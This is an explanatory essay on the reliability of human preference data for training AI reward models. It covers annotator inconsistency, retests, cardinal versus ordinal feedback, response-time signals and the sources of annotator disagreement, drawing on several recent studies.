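In the second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of seven pairs of similar prompts made the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

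The result depends heavily on the pair. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 5% of annotators on two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, 22% on two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 24% on the reactor prompts. The two software questions averaged 48 and 49, so individual swings largely canceled out. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, and adding annotators would not remove that shift. Wording may have caused it, but the prompts are not quite equivalent, since the first asks for a rapid increase in reactivity and the second for maximum power output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

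For the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which prompt was worse. In 31 of 392 cases, the annotator rated the supposedly milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

These four pairs also inflate the paper's overall figure for PluriHarms. The paper counts 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) as inconsistent because they differ by at least 15 points. In 106 of the 240, the annotator gave the higher rating to the prompt that the researchers considered worse.

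### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They drew five annotators at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. When they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, the majority label changed for 18.6% of prompts (17 prompts, according to an appendix). The more consistent half also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

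However, this part of the study did not use repeated or reworded items. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of their ratings drawn at random}}$$

Suppose an annotator considers self-harm off limits and gives all five prompts about it a 90. The ratio is 0. Another annotator gives 20 to the three prompts that ask how to avoid injury and 90 to the two that ask for methods. This annotator's ratio may be high, though they arguably read the prompts more carefully. In the earlier test, the researchers expected people to rate a question about self-injury as less harmful if it stated a protective purpose, but here doing so counts against the annotator.

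This offers another explanation for the 13-point gap. People who reject whole topics will tend to give high, uniform ratings, while people who judge case by case will give lower, more varied ones. Removing the second group would then remove a point of view rather than noise. The 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the remaining labels are more valid. No one has yet shown that filtering improves a reward model, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the question is open.

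### Would a better model of noise be enough?

Critics could accept that annotators are inconsistent and reply that statisticians already have the tools to deal with it. A developer can give each annotator $a$ a reliability parameter $\lambda_a$:

$$P_a(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\lambda_a\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

For someone who answers at random, $\lambda_a$ is near zero and their choices barely affect the scores. Similar parameters can describe items that people find hard to judge.

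Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that they are not enough, for two reasons. First, the four kinds of response need different remedies, and a single noise parameter would not distinguish a person who has no view from one whose view depends on the wording. Second, the errors are not symmetrical, because inconsistent annotators are more permissive about harm.

The second argument is weak because it rests on the variance ratio. The first is better, and the gambling experiments support it. Random error alone could not produce the pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. A model with a separate effect for pricing would fit the data well, but it wouldn't show whether the student's choice or his price was his real preference, or whether he had one at all. The developer would still have to decide which question comes closest to how people will use the system.

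For plain non-attitudes, the critics are mostly right, provided that the dataset contains repeated judgments. Without them, very different groups of annotators can produce the same result:

| Annotators | Share choosing A | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters always choose A, one-quarter always choose B | 75% | 100% |
| Half always choose A, half flip a coin | 75% | 75% |
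| Everyone chooses A three times out of four | 75% | 62.5% |

The Bradley–Terry model gives A the same lead of 1.10 in all three cases, even though a quarter of people firmly prefer B in the first case and nobody does in the second.

### Asking again after three days

Few preference datasets include a retest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study of chatbot memory, is an exception. Ten participants returned to compare the same pairs of responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, with their earlier choices hidden. They favored the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

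A 68% repeat rate is low for questions that people had asked for their own purposes, but it doesn't mean that a third of the answers were meaningless. Someone who picks their usual favorite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Some of the 24 misses may also be changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

The gap between strong and slight preferences, 73.9% versus 58.6%, could be due to chance. Even if every comparison were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points for the strong preferences and 18 for the slight ones.

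### What a dataset would need

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether annotators answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 500 of 10,000 judgments (5%) at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but that is too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. If an annotator's true rate of giving the same answer is 68%, the margin of error with 20 repeats is about 20 percentage points. All 500 repeats together would measure the whole dataset's consistency to within about 4 points.

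Next, developers should include reworded versions of items for perhaps 10–15% of the data. People other than the researchers should confirm that the two versions mean the same thing, since the reactor prompts show that this judgment is easily disputed. For comparisons, developers should also repeat some pairs with the responses in the opposite order. An "unsure" option lets annotators without an opinion answer accurately.

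For datasets that many developers will use, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same annotators to repeat 20 to 30% of items after one or two weeks, and interviewing 10 to 20 of them about how they understood the criteria. This would roughly double the cost. The interviews matter because two annotators can each answer consistently but interpret the criteria differently, and repeating items would not reveal this.

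Before using any of these checks to discard data, a developer could train one reward model on the filtered annotations and another on a random sample of the same size, then compare them on a test set. The test set should include choices that people made the same way in two sessions, and it should draw on all annotators, including those the filter removed.

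## What can comparisons not reveal?

Even if every annotator answered consistently, whatever the wording, and never clicked at random, their comparisons would still be ordinal. They would show which response is better but not by how much. Cardinal feedback, such as an amount of money, also measures the size of the difference. A developer needs this information whenever improving some responses makes others worse.

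### Counting wins can pick the wrong model

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which two models differ on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, an improvement worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is worth 99.6 more overall.

The comparisons cannot show which model is better overall because the scores for each prompt have their own unknown unit. Dividing every score for the medical prompt by 1,000 would not change which response to it is better, but it would make B the better model.

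The size of a difference also matters within a single prompt when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the mediocre outcome scores 0, the good one scores 1, and the risky action ends in catastrophe 5% of the time. If a catastrophe scores −10, the risky action averages 0.45 and is the better choice. If it scores −100, the risky action averages −4.05 and the safe action is better, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same.

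### A short proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model if it learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. "Best" refers here to the preferences of a single developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts:

1. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second.
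2. Two developers agree on both judgments. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers Model 2.
3. The developers would label every comparison identically, so their datasets are the same, however large.
4. An algorithm that receives the same data selects the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model.

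The argument depends on a trade-off, because if one model gave the better response to both prompts, comparisons would be enough. Trade-offs seem to occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run, the average fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those may have been mislabeled, in which case a higher loss does no harm.

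The theorem does not cover comparisons between whole models. A developer who picks Model 1 over Model 2 reveals which prompt matters more, even though that choice is also ordinal. But such comparisons are hard to collect, since a person might need weeks to decide which of two general chatbots they prefer.

### Why choice frequencies do not fill the gap

The Bradley–Terry model converts the share of people who prefer one response to another into a numerical gap, but a large gap can mean that the difference is obvious rather than important. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a glaring spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model can assign similar gaps to both pairs even though the difference in medical advice matters much more.

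Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the better response on each of the three prompts. Each gap in fitted score is then $\ln 99$, or about 4.6, so Model B leads by 9.2 to 4.6. If only 60% had preferred each improvement in style, B's two gaps would total 0.81 and the developer would correctly choose A. The fitted scores therefore help when people agree more about the differences that matter more, but the data don't show whether they do.

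Most datasets also contain only one judgment of each pair, so a reward model has to estimate from similar pairs how often people would prefer one option to the other. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the amounts their annotators assigned to improvements did not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair and makes no prediction about how the true gaps vary between pairs.

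### Even unlimited comparisons are not enough

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much a developer could lose this way under ideal conditions. They assume unlimited comparisons and computing power, and an annotator who never makes a mistake and will compare any two responses at any point in training.

They assume that a model already has a fixed set of strategies for answering, which they call circuits, and that further training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. They also assume that there are far more queries than the model can tell apart, so it must often use one strategy for queries that would ideally get different ones. Here is one of their examples with numbers filled in, for a model that has to treat three queries alike:

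| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Strategy 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Strategy 3 is the best choice overall, but it is never the best response to any one query. The Borda rule counts wins, so it selects Strategy 1.

A cleverer algorithm would not escape the problem. Take 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of queries that the model cannot distinguish, each with a different favorite strategy. Whatever the algorithm does, it uses at least one of those ten favorites no more than 10% of the time. The comparisons are consistent with the possibility that this group scores 1 with its favorite and almost nothing otherwise, while every other query scores about 0.01 with any strategy. Always using that favorite would give an average of 0.109:

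$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$$

The algorithm gets at most 0.019, or less than a fifth as much:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.019$$

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi prove that, for any starting model and any algorithm, there are scores for which the best achievable result beats the algorithm's result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

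The analysis also covers noisy annotators, because earlier theoretical work had shown that comparisons are sufficient if the noise depends on the size of the difference in a known way. The result depends heavily on the form of the noise. If annotators choose each response with probability proportional to its score, they pick a response worth 100 over one worth 50 two-thirds of the time, and one worth 0.02 over one worth 0.01 just as often. Under this kind of noise, the potential loss grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies.

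These results are worst cases, in which the scores are as unfavorable as possible to the algorithm, so they do not measure how much a typical developer loses. They matter most for strategies like the third one in the table, which do fairly well everywhere but lose many individual comparisons.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi suggest that backtracking is such a strategy. A model that stops to recheck its reasoning catches some errors, but on easy problems it only makes the answer longer. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, usually preferred the direct answer, both under OpenAI's published labeling instructions and under a minimal prompt. Because both answers were always correct, the test measured only the drawback of backtracking and left out cases in which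 rechecking would have corrected a wrong answer.

### The same vote can hide different stakes

Stakes can also differ between people who judge the same two responses. Suppose that 60% of users gain 1 from response A rather than B, and 40% lose 5. On average, A makes users worse off by 1.4:

$$0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 5 = -1.4$$

If everyone had a stake of 1 instead, A would make them better off by 0.2 on average. When people always choose the response they prefer, A gets 60% of the vote in both cases.

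Noisy choices help only a little. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the first population chooses A about 44% of the time. This is exactly what a population would do if every member slightly preferred B, by 0.24. The vote now points in the right direction but greatly understates the harm. If the minority lost 50 instead of 5, the average effect would fall to −19.4, but A's share of the vote would stay at about 44%, because people who lose 5 already choose B more than 99% of the time. Halpern and colleagues explain that vote shares can reliably identify the better average only if the probability of choosing a response rises in a straight line with the difference in its value. (The worst-case loss of average satisfaction that results is called distortion.)

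This calculation assumes that one person's loss of 5 and another's gain of 1 are on the same scale. Anyone who uses a cardinal method to combine people's answers has to justify that assumption.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

The most direct remedy is to ask about the size of the difference. Whitfill and Slocum had annotators rank two responses and then enter the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If $w$ is that amount, the reward model minimizes

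$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - w\big)^2\Big]$$

An improvement worth 5 now counts as much as five improvements worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing this reward selects the best available model, given accurate amounts for every pair of responses. They also adapt DPO to fit the amounts directly and call the result cardinal DPO.

Five annotators, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that adding an amount took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Some of the amounts look sensible. One annotator preferred a list of common data structures by 6.34 to a response containing only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while the better of two adequate explanations of "nuclear family" was preferred by 0.13. Annotators agreed about 67% of the time on a small shared set, but only one annotator judged each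 training item.

Three experiments compared cardinal DPO with the ordinary version. In the first, annotators judged two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also state which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in just 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 91.7% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.3%. (These add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the annotator had no preference.)

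This is the best evidence that the amounts contain useful information, but the problem tested was very small. The same people supplied the amounts and the overall verdicts, so the result partly shows that they could add up their own valuations. The researchers also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

The second experiment used an existing reward model in place of people. Cardinal DPO learned from the exact differences between that model's scores, while ordinary DPO learned only which response scored higher. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. But these labels had no noise, whereas people's estimates of value are very noisy.

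The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, on the human data:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
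| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, cardinal DPO is less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance. But the gains are small and reported without margins of error, and agreement near 50% is close to guessing. The results also depend heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, unweighted agreement was 50.0% for ordinary DPO and 65.0% for cardinal DPO; with $\beta$ at 0.25, it was 34.0% for both.

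### What is wrong with money as a measure

The annotators never had to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found little difference between hypothetical and real payments, but those studies mostly concern goods that people are used to valuing. A paid annotator who puts a price on correct medical advice is also estimating its value to someone else. Prices also depend on how people arrive at them, as the student who contradicted his own choices between bets showed. Here annotators ranked the responses before pricing the difference, so the amount could not reverse the order, but it could still be too large or too small.

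Unequal wealth causes a different problem, because the theory assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A rich annotator may offer $50 for an improvement that a poorer one values just as much but prices at $5. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, so that everyone's answers had the same spread.

That correction cannot separate wealth from strength of feeling. If the 40% who lose 5 in the earlier example care five times as much as the others about every pair they judge, dividing by the standard deviation would shrink their stakes to match everyone else's. The correction is safer for weighing prompts against each other than for weighing people.

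A developer may not need to know how much better one response is in every pair. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi cite a result in voting theory that a small number of cardinal judgments, growing only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, can limit the worst-case loss to a constant factor. For example, annotators could flag especially bad responses. They could also declare a tie unless one response is much better, which would stop slight improvements in style from counting as wins. This would work only for tasks where a coarse standard of success is enough.

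### Two comparisons from the same person

Developers can also learn more from ordinary comparisons if they record which ones came from the same annotator. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study a model in which each response has a list of numerical features and each annotator has a weight for each feature. An annotator's score for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights can be positive or negative, in any proportion, but their overall size is the same for every annotator, so no one has stronger preferences overall than anyone else.

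Under these assumptions, one comparison per annotator is enough to find the response with the highest average score. This does not contradict the 60–40 example, because the method needs questions about every combination of features, and a person who cares little about one feature must care more about others. If 40% of users had stronger feelings about everything, the assumption of equal length would be false and the average could be wrong.

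One comparison each still cannot show how far people differ. Suppose that a population divides evenly, either between people who want short replies and people who want long ones, or between people who like jokes and people who don't. Two questions produce these results:

| | People differ over length | People differ over jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a short joke over a long serious reply | 50% | 50% |
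| Choose a short serious reply over a long joke | 50% | 50% |
| Make the same choice of length both times | 100% | 0% |

Only the last row distinguishes the populations, and it requires two answers from the same person. The distinction matters to a developer who doesn't want to please half the users at the expense of the other half, because a shorter reply would do that in the first population but would bother nobody in the second.

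Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the full distribution of weights in their model. One comparison is also enough if annotators report whether the strength of their preference exceeds a threshold, and almost any threshold works. But the threshold has to mean the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful because people use rating scales so differently. Both results also assume a very large pool of annotators. For most developers, the practical lesson is that anonymous datasets should keep a random identifier for each annotator, so that comparisons by the same person can be linked.

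### Choosing the best of three

A choice among three responses can show which ones appeal to the same people. Suppose annotators compare two almost identical lists of career advice and one essay, and every pairwise comparison splits evenly. If people's opinions of the responses were unrelated, each would win a three-way choice a third of the time. But if half of the annotators like lists and half like essays, the essay wins half the time and the lists split the other half.

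*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this more generally for scores that vary across people according to a joint normal distribution. With three or more responses, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pairwise results. Best-of-three choices determine the averages and correlations, apart from the zero point and the overall unit. A developer can then use a person's past choices to predict which new responses they will like. Because the unit remains unknown, these choices would not show whether one population cares more than another.

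Asking annotators to pick a favorite of three responses means they have to read an extra response, but some projects already collect enough information. Contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time for Ouyang and colleagues, and each ranking also gives the contractor's favorite of any three responses in it. A developer loses this information by storing the rankings as separate, anonymous pairs.

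### Timing the answer

Response times are even easier to collect, since software can record them without asking extra questions. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold $a$ for one option or $-a$ for the other. The average rate of buildup, which is positive toward the first option and negative toward the second, equals the difference in their rewards.

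If $Y$ is 1 when the annotator picks the first response and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is the time taken to decide, then

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = a\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

With $a = 0.5$, the choice probabilities are those of the Bradley–Terry model. People then choose the better response 98.2% of the time when the reward difference is 4, and 99.97% of the time when it is 8. A developer would need a few hundred choices to distinguish the two differences reliably. But the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.12 at a difference of 4 to 0.06 at a difference of 8, in the model's units.

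In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that this advantage grows with the size of the rewards. For rewards that are linear in a response's features, the variance of estimates grows exponentially with reward size when they use choices alone, but only linearly when they also use response times. Their method also outperformed choice-only learning in tests with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. But they assume that everyone shares the same reward function.

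When people's preferences differ, dividing the average choice by the average time no longer gives their mean preference. In the 60–40 example, it gives −0.33 instead of −1.4. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) converts each answer into its own estimate of preference strength before averaging. It derives a weight for any response time so that the weighted choices average to the true mean preference, even if each annotator is anonymous and answers only once. The method works without knowing the threshold $a$, provided it is the same for everyone.

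A test of the method used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The aim was to recover the average weight they gave to money and delay. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998, while Bradley–Terry leveled off at 0.993–0.994. Both scores are very close to 1, so the practical gain in this task was slight.

Choices between chatbot responses are much harder to time. Reading two long answers may take a minute, and differences in reading time can easily hide differences in the time spent deciding. Some annotators are also faster or more cautious than others, and someone who clicks at random without reading will appear to have very strong preferences.

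*ResponseRank* addresses part of this problem by comparing response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator. It trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to faster choices, using only the order of the times. In simulations, it matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. However, its test on language data measured preference strength by agreement between annotators rather than by response times, which standard preference datasets do not yet include.

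In the medical example, even perfectly measured response times would not show which error matters more. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake in two seconds and need several minutes to notice a dangerous dose. The drift-diffusion model would assign the stronger preference to the quick choice, although the slow one matters far more. Developers who want to know how much harm an error could do have to ask about that directly.

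## Why do annotators disagree with each other?

The contractors who labeled data for Ouyang and colleagues had passed a screening test, followed shared instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases. Two of them still disagreed about which of two responses was better more than a quarter of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from annotators who are inconsistent in their own judgments, but annotators also read prompts differently, notice different mistakes and have different tastes. A developer who knows the cause can decide whether to correct the minority's labels, override them by majority vote or keep them.

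### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. This overstates how much they have in common, because people who ignore the items completely will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

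Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs. Each chooses the first response 50 times, and they agree on 70 pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement on 50, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Now suppose a second pair of annotators sorts 100 replies into harmful and harmless. Each flags ten as harmful, and three of these are the same. They agree on 86 replies, the three that both flagged and the 83 that neither did. But two people who each flagged ten replies at random would agree on 82 on average, so this pair's kappa is only 0.22, lower than the first pair's even though they agree more often.

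Other statistics extend the idea. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing judgments and ratings on a scale. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. In its quadratic form, the penalty is the square of the distance between two answers. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", the penalty is 1 for a tie against a slight preference, 4 for two opposite slight preferences, and 16 for two opposite strong preferences.

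### What annotators disagree about

Most public preference datasets contain one judgment per pair of responses, or only a combined label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual judgments behind two large datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point gap between the two responses' ratings as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant preference.

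If a pair counts as split when annotators favored different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. HelpSteer2's original release left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, this means the average squared distance between two annotators' ratings was only 27% smaller than expected by chance. These values are typical. Dsouza and Kovatchev's student annotators reached about 0.4, and the 72.6% raw agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of 0.45 if they chose each side equally often and never chose a tie. The statistics and scales differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

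To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten sources of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several sources, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
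| Response style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Refusal on grounds of inability | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
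| Errors | False or broken content | 14% | 24% |

When one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one response described itself as a robust, scalable database, and the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

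Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the splits involve matters such as length, complexity or how to read an ambiguous prompt, and that most disagreement therefore comes from individual taste rather than error. The table describes split pairs well, but it is weaker evidence about causes because the researchers classified only pairs that had split. Responses also differ in length when annotators agree, and without knowing how often, we can't tell how much disagreement length explains. Random clicking could also be mistaken for taste. If an annotator clicked at random on the necklace question, the resulting split would look like a difference in taste.

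The last row covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators. Some annotators miss these mistakes or consider them less serious than others do. The list has no category for careless annotators, so it is not evidence that carelessness is rare.

### How models treat a split vote

A reward model trained on every individual judgment could in principle learn which pairs divide people, because the logistic loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the annotators' vote shares. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens on new pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, using either the majority's choice or all the individual judgments. They also had a language model judge the pairs, using the instructions from a widely used benchmark.

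For MultiPref, the table shows the average probability that the reward models assigned to whichever response they favored, and how often the AI judge named a winner instead of a tie:

| Annotators' verdict | Reward model, majority labels | Reward model, all labels | AI judge names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, nobody opposed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| Mostly ties | 66.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
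| Split | 79.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| Split, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |

Training on all the judgments made the reward model less confident overall, but hardly less confident about pairs on which annotators disagreed than about pairs on which they agreed. On HelpSteer2 the difference was small but in the right direction, with confidence of 67.8% where annotators disagreed and 71.8% where they agreed.

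Another test measured how often a reward model's score gap was smaller for a random pair of responses that annotators disagreed on than for a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would give 50%. The rate was 44–49% for the Bradley–Terry models, so a small gap between two scores is not a sign that people disagree. Models that predict a spread of opinion for each response did better, at 55–65%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an AI judge should declare a tie when annotators are split between two responses. Whether it should depends on the judge's purpose, because a judge meant to predict the majority should pick a winner when the vote is three to one. But developers who adopt a cautious policy for contested requests can receive lower scores as a result. When annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge favored the complying response 68% of the time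 and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user to clarify.

The researchers then used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests with a language model as judge. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge scored compliance higher every time.

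### Do groups disagree, or do individuals?

If annotators disagreed mainly because they belonged to different social groups, a developer could represent their views by recruiting enough people from each group. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides data that can test this. Its 1,095 participants were almost evenly divided between the United States and Germany. Each read five prompts about gender with responses from an uncensored chatbot, and rated every response for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three participants rating each response.

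Participants disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". By this measure, people with the same tendencies can still disagree often. If three people each have a 50% chance of picking the same most popular answer and a 12.5% chance of picking each of the other four, at least two will give different answers 87% of the time.

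Some groups rated differently on average. The paper reports that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so if 40% of women agreed that a response was toxic, the statistical model would predict about 35% for otherwise similar men. If 40% of White participants found a response emotionally aware, the model would predict about 49% for Black participants. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for sensitivity and emotional awareness, and people in their fifties gave lower ratings for helpfulness than people under 31. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

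But people within each group also disagreed with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and among men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Someone's group is therefore a weak guide to how they will rate a particular response. A balanced panel can correct an average that leans toward one group, but most of the disagreement will remain.

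The ratings also suggest how people can agree about a response's qualities but disagree about whether to prefer it. When annotators rated a response as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic 20.8% of the time. Two people who saw both qualities could weigh them differently when asked for one overall choice.

### Does keeping the disagreement improve training?

Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to train seven open language models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, using DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. (On a sample of 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time.) The researchers varied the number of points on the scale and the way they combined different people's ratings:

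| Toxicity labels used for training | Number of labels | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Every rating, reduced to three points | 5,475 | 0.225 |
| Every rating, reduced to two points | Fewer, since neutral ratings drop out | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.158 |
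| One participant's rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | 0.039 |

The paper reports that preserving disagreement was 53% more effective than majority voting, and that a five-point scale was 22% more effective than a two-point one. Each percentage compares the sizes of two reductions, which differ by 0.084 in the first case and 0.044 in the second, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that started at 0.50 would end at 0.26 with every rating kept on the five-point scale, 0.34 with majority labels and 0.30 with the two-point scale.

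The training sets also differed in size. The researchers matched the amount of data when they compared demographic groups, but not when they compared ways of handling disagreement. Keeping every rating gave about three times as many labels as taking a majority vote. The unanimous set was smaller still, because participants disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses, leaving roughly 260. The poor result from that set may therefore have little to do with consensus.

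Size alone cannot explain the whole pattern, because averaging also gives one label per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. When three people choose among five options, they often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The majority vote is then just one person's rating, which would be a simpler explanation for why majority voting scored low and barely beat using one rating from the start.

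Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a meaningful signal. Their results are equally compatible with the older view that it is noise, since averaging is the standard way to reduce random error. Under both views, an average is better than a vote when there are few annotators and the scale is fine.

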